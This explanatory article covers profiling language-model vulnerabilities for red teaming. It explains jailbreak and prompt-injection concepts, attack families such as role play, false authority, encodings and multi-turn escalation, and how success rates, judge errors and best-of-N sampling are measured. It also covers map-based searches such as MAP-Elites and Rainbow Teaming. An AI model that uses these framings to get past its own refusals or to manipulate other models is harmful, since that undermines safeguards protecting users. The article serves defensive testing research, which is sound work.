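# Profiling the vulnerabilities of language models for adversarial testing, and the use of human psychological concepts

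## What is a vulnerability profile of a language model?

A vulnerability profile is a record of how often a language model fails under each of several kinds of attack, and how uncertain each figure is. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train these assistants to refuse certain requests, such as for help with weapons or fraud, and testers look for the conditions under which the refusals fail. Testers, including the security firm Mindgard, increasingly profile a model before they begin their main attack. Some describe their findings in terms from human psychology, a practice researchers disagree about.

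### Where refusals come from

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the typical stages in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The developer first trains the model only to predict what comes next in a vast body of internet text, then trains it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. Next, people compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the chat model to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely. The model learns to refuse because the examples and rewards in these later stages favour declining harmful requests. Most of what it learned from the internet text remains, and NIST warns that attackers can target the later training to bring unwanted capabilities back.

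Training shifts the probabilities of different replies rather than installing a fixed rule for each forbidden topic. The model generalises from its training examples to new requests, sometimes wrongly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material. o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which sounded slightly more sinister. The paper attributes this to refusal training's focus on the apparent intent of a request, which a user can disguise. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the content of the answer instead, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The resulting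 behaviour is still learned, but the paper reports that it is safer on ambiguous requests and that the remaining failures are milder.

NIST describes two ways people exploit this by hand. A "competing objectives" attack sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. A "mismatched generalization" attack puts the request in a form that the model can handle because of its general training, but that its safety training did not cover.

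Chance also affects how a model responds to a harmful request. Chat models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 undisguised harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, under different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). These models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and most of the least stable cases were requests for copyrighted text, so the percentages are weak evidence about other models or more serious subjects.

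A model that refuses once may comply on the next try. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n; with p at 7%, ten attempts would give about even odds. Real attempts are not independent, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a similar result, with sophisticated attackers succeeding around half the time when they had ten attempts. Those attackers faced whatever safeguards were in place, and developers increasingly filter a model's inputs and outputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A tester therefore has to state whether a profile describes the model alone or the whole product.

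### The basic terms

Red teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find failures before others do. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) traces the idea to military and cybersecurity practice. Human red teamers bring contextual and cultural judgement, but they are expensive, and scarce for languages such as Yoruba. In automated red teaming, a program writes and refines the attacks with little human involvement. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker had a higher average success rate than human red teamers on one set of prompt-injection tests, but acknowledges that people may find classes of attack that it misses.

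A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the user who types it. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

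An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same kind of pressure or framing, such as role play or a false claim of authority. The family is separate from the subject of the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026), a test from an industry consortium, uses "hazard" for the harm that could result, such as violent crime or self-harm, and "attack" for the means of inducing the model to contribute to it. A tester can try any attack with any hazard. The benchmark divides attacks into four families and seventeen mechanisms within them, and places each attack under only one mechanism. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI, instead uses 67 techniques and combines them freely. Benchmarks have no common scheme, so two profiles of the same model can differ merely because the testers defined the families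 differently.

The usual figure for each family is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, for which an attack succeeded. If one of ten attempts at a single behaviour succeeds, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by behaviours. Because there are many thousands of replies, testers mostly use a judge model, a language model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Judge models sometimes miss failures and sometimes flag safe responses. In a sample of 600 attempts that people had also labelled, the automated judging of Timm and colleagues missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

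### What a profile adds to a score or a list

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of two models with each of three attack families. The first model fails ten times in every family. The second fails twice under role play, twice under false authority and 26 times when the request arrives in an unusual encoding. Both models fail 10% of the time overall, so a single score would rank them equal, but a profile shows that the second model's main weakness is unusual encodings, which gives its developer an obvious place to start. The profile also shows how uncertain these rates are. With 100 attempts per family, the 95% interval is about 18% to 35% for the 26 failures and under 1% to 7% for the two failures, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

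Published scores can hide differences just as large. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, first with plain harmful requests and then with jailbroken versions of the same requests. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but this rise came almost entirely from the three smaller systems, whose rates rose by about 21 percentage points. The average for the five larger systems barely changed, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbroken requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say whether this reflects real robustness, a failure to interpret the altered requests, errors in judging the responses, or refusals triggered simply because a request looked like a jailbreak.

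A profile requires much better data than a score does. Results by attack category for each system would be the start of a profile, but Maple and colleagues have withheld them for now. They could not give adequate margins of error because their judges erred too often and the attacks reused only 24 requests per hazard.

A list of known attacks records what once worked somewhere, but it gives no failure rate for the model being tested. It also goes out of date quickly, because providers patch prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expect the mechanism behind a prompt to outlast its wording, so they take mechanisms from public sources and write new prompts that use them.

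One argument for profiling is that nobody can try every possible attack. The 67 techniques of Timm and colleagues combine into more than 100 million valid variants, of which they screened 1,500. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and 63 were "universal" jailbreaks of the model Grok 4.5, meaning that each succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five risk domains. An experienced red teamer put together the other 500, and 385 of them were universal jailbreaks. Knowing what tends to work thus raised the share of universal jailbreaks from about 6% to 77%. But the red teamer drew on general experience and did not tune the variants to any one model, so the comparison does not measure what a model-specific profile would add.

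That depends on how much models differ. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques helped across the models they could break, while the effect of others varied by model and domain. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes an automated attacker that learns which style of attack to use. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to hypothetical framings and manipulation through authority, and GPT-4o to historical and role-play scenarios. Both models are now old. The finding is also based on how often the attacker chose each style, which partly reflects its search policy.

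### From role play to long conversations

Ordinary users spread the first well-known jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities. The prompts typically gave the model a persona free of restrictions, wrapped the request in a story or claimed an exemption from the usual rules. The most famous pattern was called "Do Anything Now". Safety training has since made such prompts much less effective, according to *AMT-X* (2026), although variants persist. During 2023 researchers also began to automate the search for jailbreaks. One method used a model's internal gradients to compute strings of characters that trigger compliance, but the strings look unnatural and filters easily flag them. Another, PAIR, had a second language model revise a prompt based on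 each reply, and it succeeded in about twenty queries.

By 2024 researchers were spreading a harmful request over a conversation. The Crescendo method, as summarised in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), escalates through innocuous requests so that no single message looks unsafe. *AMT-X* gives a success rate above 70% for human attacks over several turns, against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-prompt attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rates for the kinds of request that had least often worked as single prompts rose by up to 44.8% when the exchange ran to six turns. Part of such a gain may come from the extra chances that a longer exchange offers. *MT-JailBench* (2026) fixes the number of turns and retries before comparing attacks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published success rates directly, because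 the studies differ in target versions, turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

### Four things that "using psychology" can mean

Gradual escalation resembles how people persuade one another to do things, and some researchers have borrowed both ideas and terms from psychology. "Using psychology" covers at least four activities, and evidence for one may not support another.

Statistical borrowing applies methods from psychological testing to the results of model tests. For example, Cohen's kappa, devised by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that a language model has a mind. In Larsen's study, two judge models gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses both rated, but kappa was only 0.62. This implies that they would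 have agreed on about 71% by chance alone. Chance agreement is high like this when most responses are refusals.

Tactical borrowing means testing models with persuasion techniques that work on people. *Automating Deception* (2025) tested seven models from three families with five-turn conversations based on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Such a test can expose a weakness in a model even if the cause is entirely different from the cause in people.

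Trait description summarises a model's behaviour using terms from personality psychology. A tester might give a model a standard personality questionnaire, score its answers as they would a person's, and report high agreeableness, the tendency to cooperate and avoid conflict. This label is useful in security work only if it also describes how the model behaves outside the questionnaire, especially under attack.

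To make a causal claim is to say that a human-like process produces the failure. For example, a model might comply with a supposed expert because it defers to authority, much as a junior employee might. The explanation based on competing objectives doesn't require such a process. It requires only that the model's training to follow instructions outweighed its training to refuse in this case. Under both explanations, the attack should often work, so a high success rate doesn't show which is correct. Technical writing can also blur the difference. NIST describes some attacks as "playing into a model's drive to follow user-provided instructions", where "drive" could be shorthand for a pattern learned in training or mean something more.

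## How is a weakness measured, and when are two models comparable?

A vulnerability profile consists of attack success rates, which can vary widely for the same model depending on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester picks 20 harmful behaviours, such as writing a phishing email, words each one as five prompts and tries every prompt ten times. That makes 100 prompts and 1,000 attempts. If 50 attempts succeed, on 20 different prompts that belong to eight behaviours, the attack success rate is 5% by attempts, 20% by prompts and 40% by behaviours. All three figures are correct, but if one tester reports 5% and another reports 40%, readers may think the figures describe different models.

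Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of this kind do not support their conclusions. The researchers treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for patients in general. They argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, for example, would not show which treatment is better. The second, "measurement validity", is that each rate estimates the probability in question. Even with a large sample, this condition fails if the test requests are not actually harmful, or if the judge model makes more mistakes on one system than on the other.

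### One try or the best of many

Published studies often break the first condition in how they combine attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an attack success rate, despite its name, usually counts the goals an attacker achieved rather than the attacks that worked. Some testers make one try per goal, while others make many and count the goal as achieved if any try works. Still others run many attacks on every goal and report the success rate of the best attack. Studies also differ in whether the attacker tuned the attack on the target model or developed it on another one. These variants have no standard names, and researchers have used "Top-1" for more than one of them.

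The choice of measurement can affect the reported success rate more than the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, both against an open Llama 2 model. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% came from a single reply. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

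That figure comes from the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − p)^k, for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. With p at 1% and k at 100, it gives 63%.

Putting a model's average rate into this formula gives the right answer only if every prompt has the same p. Suppose p is 2% for half the prompts and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each prompt, those in the first half have each broken with probability 87% and those in the second half never have, so the expected share of broken prompts is 43%. If instead one prompt in a hundred always breaks and the rest never do, the share stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. A single-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts.

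Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it also moved more requests from practically zero to slightly above it, and a small chance on each try can become a large chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

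Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. By 15 attempts, the attack with the lower single-try success rate had overtaken the other. Two models could swap places in the same way, because the reversal requires only a different spread of p across prompts.

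A tester who cannot run 1,000 attempts per prompt might run 100, estimate p for each prompt and apply the formula to each estimate. This underestimates the risk, because every prompt with no successes gets an estimate of zero. A prompt with a p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, yet it is almost certain to produce at least one in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues instead model the spread of p across all the prompts by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under this assumption, the share of unbroken prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. The share broken after N attempts is then about 1 − (1 − R)·(n/N)^α, where R is the share broken after a smaller number n. If 60% of prompts have broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is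 84%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the prompt-by-prompt method. The fitted values apply only to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge that produced them. The Beta curve also implies that an attack will eventually succeed on every prompt, which a test of 1,000 attempts can't confirm.

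Repeating the same prompts is also no substitute for testing more prompts. If a model always or never fails on a given prompt, trying each of 50 prompts 20 times provides no more information about its general weakness than trying each one once. A margin of error that treats the 1,000 attempts as independent observations would be far too narrow.

### What the judge gets wrong

So far the examples have assumed that the tester knows which attempts succeeded. In practice a judge model usually decides, and its mistakes change the rate in a predictable way. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. On average,

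observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Two equally weak models can appear different if the judge wrongly flags safe responses from one more often than from the other. Suppose both models fail 5% of the time and the judge catches 90% of each model's failures. If the judge also flags 2% of the first model's safe responses and 8% of the second's, the observed failure rates are 6.4% and 12.1%. The second model then looks almost twice as weak as the first, but more than half of its apparent failures are false alarms.

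Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model that gave a distinctive kind of safe response which two judges often mistook for a harmful one. The judges rarely made this error on other models. The paper also shows that a judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both systems. In its example, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true rate of 50%, but the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other because the mix of misses and false alarms differs.

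Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that judge errors make low rates appear higher and high rates appear lower. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the judge's false positive rate and s is its true positive rate. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues found in their own judging, this rate is about 9%. A true rate of 2% would appear as 3.8% and a true rate of 50% as about 39%, so this judge would make a robust model and a weak one look more alike than they are.

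If s and f are known, rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

Both models in the example then come out at 5%, as they should. To estimate s and f, a tester has people label a sample of responses and compares their labels with the judge's. Using a sample adds uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for it. For the first model, with 100 safe responses in the labelled sample, the formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%, even with unlimited automated attempts. With 1,000 safe responses, the interval narrows to about 4% to 6%. Labelling more real failures would hardly help, because at low failure rates almost all the uncertainty comes from f. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide which kind of response needs more labels.

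Because labelling is expensive, testers may estimate s and f once and use them for every model, but this can distort the comparison. In the example, a tester who used the average false-alarm rate of 5% for both models would get corrected rates of 1.6% and 8.4%. The gap should be zero, but the correction widens it from 5.7 points to 6.7. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the error from sharing estimates grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), so it is worst with weak judges. In a case study with biology exam questions, two judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and a comparison with shared estimates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison.

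The best direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit in which people labelled 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time for one model's replies to plain harmful requests, and up to 58% for another's. The title exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because people labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases, such as outright refusals. But the audit also found that a judge's accuracy depends on the pairing of model and attack, which is a serious problem for profiles because they compare those pairings.

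Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some behaviours the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses independently, 100 attempts per prompt will produce at least one apparent success on about 87% of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case that fits this pattern. In one comparison, an attack that relies on a very large number of attempts had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This correction does not account for failures that the judge missed. It suits tests that stop at the first flagged response. The paper recommends instead collecting several flagged responses per behaviour,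 which makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful.

### What counts as a failure

A judge can be accurate only relative to some definition of failure, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom state one clearly. They examined a well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests, on which models had "failed" 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, so a high failure rate on such a set may just mean that the model is helpful. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break the OpenAI policy behind that category if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

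Definitions also differ on whether an answer must be usable to count as harmful. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any response that complied as harmful, even if it contained, for example, malicious code that would not run. A tester who counts only usable help would report a lower rate for the same responses. Partial answers raise a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI now trains its models to give the safe part of an answer where they can. A judge that treats everything except a refusal as a failure would make such a model look weaker than one that refuses outright.

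Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In one case cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36% for the same attack. Studies need to give the judge's instruction template as well as its model, because *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both.

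Failure rates for different hazards are also hard to compare, even within one model, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of one hazard's requests against another's. A model that fails more often on hate speech than on fraud may be weaker on hate speech, or the hate-speech requests may be easier to get answered. Comparisons between attack families are more reliable if the tester uses the same requests for every family.

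### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so a test that gives every model the same prompts can miss weaknesses they would find, even though it seems fair. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed set of known attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr's team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used considerable computing power on them. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

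This is strong evidence that a low rate on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how a model would fare against a determined attacker. It doesn't show that every model with a low rate is equally weak, because the study tested added defences rather than a representative selection of models. The results also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one.

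NIST also experimented with prompt injection against AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It concluded that evaluations need to adapt and that several attempts may give more realistic results than one. According to Weights & Biases' summary of that work, *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated their attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which the attacker can adapt to the target's earlier replies. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0 to 1%, so a test that stopped there would have found almost no successful attacks to compare.

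Fixed tests are still useful because they are inexpensive to run, repeatable, and can show whether a new version of a model is more vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor resisted. But once a developer has trained a model on a test's prompts, its results are no longer comparable with those of other models, because a lower attack success rate may reflect only that training.

In an adaptive test, the attacker writes different prompts for each model, so the tester can equalize the attacker's effort but not the prompts. Each model should face the same attacker, with the same starting knowledge and access and the same budget of queries, computing power and human time. Even then, an attacker developed mainly against one model may do better against that model and related ones, so a fair comparison needs more than one kind of attacker.

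### What to hold equal

A developer or business can use the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's messages, to tell a model to be more careful or more permissive. A tester can compare the models themselves by giving both the same system prompt, or compare what customers get by using each product's own. Either is reasonable if the report states which was used.

Sampling settings include the temperature, other rules for choosing the next word and the maximum length of a reply. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a finding that measured success rates fell as models wrote longer replies, and they suspect that the judge's error rate changed with length. The same temperature can also produce more variety in one model than in another, so it helps to run each model at its usual settings as well as at a common one.

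Two models are comparable only if they are tested with the same number of attempts, the same number of turns in each conversation and the same rule for stopping. Rankings can reverse as attempts increase, so success rates at several points, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, are much more useful than a single figure. The tester should also give both models the same requests and calculate the uncertainty of the overall difference from the differences on each request, so that a few unusually easy requests aren't mistaken for a difference between models.

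Comparing two models requires the same definition of harm and the same judge with the same instructions for both, but the tester should measure the judge's errors on each model separately. The test material sometimes has to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, measuring toxic speech in English and French requires one definition but different material for each language.

Outer filters are the hardest condition to equalise. Commercial services often have them, but testers normally run downloaded open-weight models without any. Outside testers often can't switch off a provider's filters, or even tell whether a filter or the model blocked a request. The comparison is then between two products, so a low attack success rate for the filtered one does not show that its underlying model is harder to jailbreak.

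## How can the weak points of a model be mapped?

A tester can measure a success rate for every attack family on a list, but finding unlisted weak points takes a search. Most automated attacks search for the single worst failure by varying a promising prompt, keeping whichever version works best and repeating. This quickly proves that a model can fail, but the search tends to settle on one kind of attack, and a developer who fixes that weakness still doesn't know how many others there are.

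A quality-diversity search keeps the best example it finds in each region of a space, instead of one overall best. Most work of this kind on language models builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computation. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot design. MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot it can find for each combination of height and weight, so the designer also learns which combinations are always slow.

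### A map worked by hand

MAP-Elites needs a score to maximise and a few features to use as axes. Suppose a tester scores each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful) and counts anything above 0.5 as a failure. The tester picks two features of the prompt as axes: how indirect the request is and how much authority the requester claims. Dividing each axis into three ranges gives a grid of nine cells.

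The tester runs a few seed prompts on the target model and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. For example, a direct request with no claim of authority might score 0.1, a direct request with a strong claim 0.6, and a very indirect request with no claim 0.3.

The algorithm then repeats one cycle. It picks a stored prompt at random, varies it, runs the new prompt, scores the response and works out which cell the new prompt belongs to. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the new prompt goes in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. Five cycles might go like this:

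1. The 0.1 prompt yields a partly indirect request with no claim of authority, which scores 0.2. Its cell is empty, so it goes in despite the low score.
2. The 0.6 prompt yields another direct request with a strong claim, which scores 0.5. The occupant is better, so the new prompt goes.
3. The 0.2 prompt yields a partly indirect request with some authority. It scores 0.7 and enters an empty cell.
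4. The 0.7 prompt yields a very indirect request with no authority. It scores 0.4 and replaces the seed that scored 0.3.
5. The 0.4 prompt yields a partly indirect request with some authority. It scores 0.9 and replaces the 0.7.

| | Direct | Partly indirect | Very indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No authority** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Some authority** | empty | 0.9 | empty |
| **Strong authority** | 0.6 | empty | empty |

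After eight prompts, five of the map's nine cells are filled, a coverage of 56%, and two of those five are failing cells. The peak score is 0.9, and the sum of the scores, which researchers call the QD-score, is 2.2.

A search for the single worst failure would have dropped the 0.2 prompt, because it had already found a 0.6 prompt. In this run, the 0.9 prompt descended from the 0.2 prompt. Mouret and Clune argue that MAP-Elites often finds a better top solution than searches that look only for the best one, because it can reach strong solutions through weaker ones. They called their experiments, on neural networks and soft robots, preliminary.

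Maps like this are easy to misread. Each cell shows only the best score found there, so a score of 0.9 doesn't show how often prompts of that kind succeed. Cells that the search visits more often also have more chances to get a high score. A tester who wants a vulnerability profile therefore has to write fresh prompts for each cell and count how many succeed. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty because no prompt has that combination of features or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell therefore doesn't mean that the model is safe there.

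### Rainbow Teaming and its successors

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted the MAP-Elites algorithm to red team language models. Its grid had 100 cells, each pairing one of ten risk categories, such as self-harm, with one of ten attack styles, such as role play.

The original algorithm varies a solution and then measures where the result belongs on the map. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the cell first, favouring cells whose current prompts were weak, and had a language model vary a stored prompt to fit it. This avoids errors in classifying prompts, but a prompt's place on the map then shows what the researchers requested, which the prompt itself may not match.

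Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the score with a comparison. A judge model compared the target's responses to the old and new prompts and chose the more unsafe one by majority vote over several rounds. Their reasons were that models' judgments match people's more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one, and that a fixed scale stops being useful once prompts reach the top of it.

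After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts got unsafe responses from two Llama models, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged which responses were unsafe. On a small sample, it agreed with people 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 83% of the time. The rates are shares of cells after roughly 20 tries per cell, so they aren't comparable with single-try success rates. Because nearly every cell fails, the map also shows little about where a model is weaker.

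The detours helped, since success rates were lower when the search ignored its stored prompts or when it varied each prompt only within its own cell. Training a model on the stored prompts made it more resistant to attacks it had not seen, including further rounds of the same search.

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so a run on this grid yields at most 100. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several, and reports 10,418 unique prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the older method. Much of that gain comes from keeping more prompts per cell, so the success rate is more informative. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% over twelve models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This was slightly better than AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method, and took 1.45 hours instead of 13.50.

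*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the grid to train several specialised attacker models, which can then write new prompts without a fresh search. The paper reports a QD-score about 26% higher and coverage about 28% higher than earlier ways of training an attacker achieved. The targets included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat.

The method can also compare models. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, built a grid of 216 cells from six strategies, six text encodings and six prompt lengths, and the search filled 36 of them. GPT-4o-mini was weakest against hypothetical and multi-turn framings combined with an encoding, and Gemini 2.0 Flash against direct requests and multi-turn framings, also combined with an encoding. No strategy scored above 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

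These are older models, and the flat result for Claude is hard to interpret. Mitra's judge is a rule that looks for refusal phrases and gives 0.4 to any response it classes as ambiguous, so the map may reflect the rule as much as the model. Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge got about 12% wrong, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Every prompt also used the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request, so the map can show which framings a model engages with, but not which would get harmful help from it.

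All these grids depend on axes that someone chose. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, instead group prompts into "species" by how similar their texts are. They sorted 3,139 prompts using two measures. One compares numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning, and the other uses a model to estimate whether each of two prompts implies the other.

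The choice of measure greatly changed the map. With one clustering method, the first measure gave 167 species, and only 1.7% of their members were off topic. The second gave 10 species, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and 80.6% of the members were off topic. This clustering method links prompts in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one species even if A and C have nothing in common.

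Shelar and Desell then ran ten full searches with each version. A version that ended with a median of two species reached the same median score, 0.80, as one that ended with 55. Having more species did not reliably make the prompts more varied either. With automatic grouping, researchers therefore choose a similarity measure instead of axes, and the number of regions found is a poor measure of how widely a search has explored.

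### Three models on one grid

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a much finer grid to study the shape of the failing regions. One axis is how indirect the query is, from a plain request to a highly metaphorical one. The other is claimed authority, from none to that of an administrator or expert. Each axis has 25 levels, which makes 625 cells.

The search started from 100 seed prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations on each model. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated every response for ten categories of harm, including violence, fraud and malware. A prompt's score, which the paper calls Alignment Deviation, is the highest of the ten ratings. A cell counts as failing if its highest-scoring prompt exceeds 0.5.

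| Model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Mean score | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The map of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, shows uniformly high scores except in a few thin channels. The map of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is patchy, with failures clustered where requests are fairly direct and claim little or moderate authority, and along the edge where they claim the most authority. A small change in directness or claimed authority can change the result. GPT-5-Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, has nearly uniform scores just under the threshold.

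Munshi and colleagues conclude that Llama-3-8B's safety training is shallow, that GPT-OSS-20B has weaknesses its developer could fix one by one, and that GPT-5-Mini has a stronger kind of alignment. If they are right, the two weaker models need different remedies. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites reached 63.04% of the cells, while random prompts with the same budget reached 5.28%.

### How far to trust the maps

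Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper lists 173 failing cells at 7.20% coverage for one of the methods it compares with MAP-Elites, but 7.20% of the grid is only 45 cells. The abstract gives coverage of "up to 63%", while the results table has 72.32% for GPT-5-Mini. These errors alone don't undermine the figures for the three main maps, which agree with one another, but are a reason to want an independent rerun.

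The score of 0.50 is a more serious problem. All five search methods that Munshi and colleagues tried on GPT-5-Mini peaked at exactly 0.50, which is also the threshold for a failing cell. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the scoring may be responsible. The paper sets a weight of 0.5 for balancing the judges' votes (safe or unsafe) against their probabilities. If the score is a simple average of the two, a response that both judges vote safe can't exceed 0.50, and a response that only one judge flags scores exactly 0.50 when both judges are fully confident. The peak isn't unique to GPT-5-Mini, since a gradient-based attack also peaked at 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, where MAP-Elites reached 1.00.

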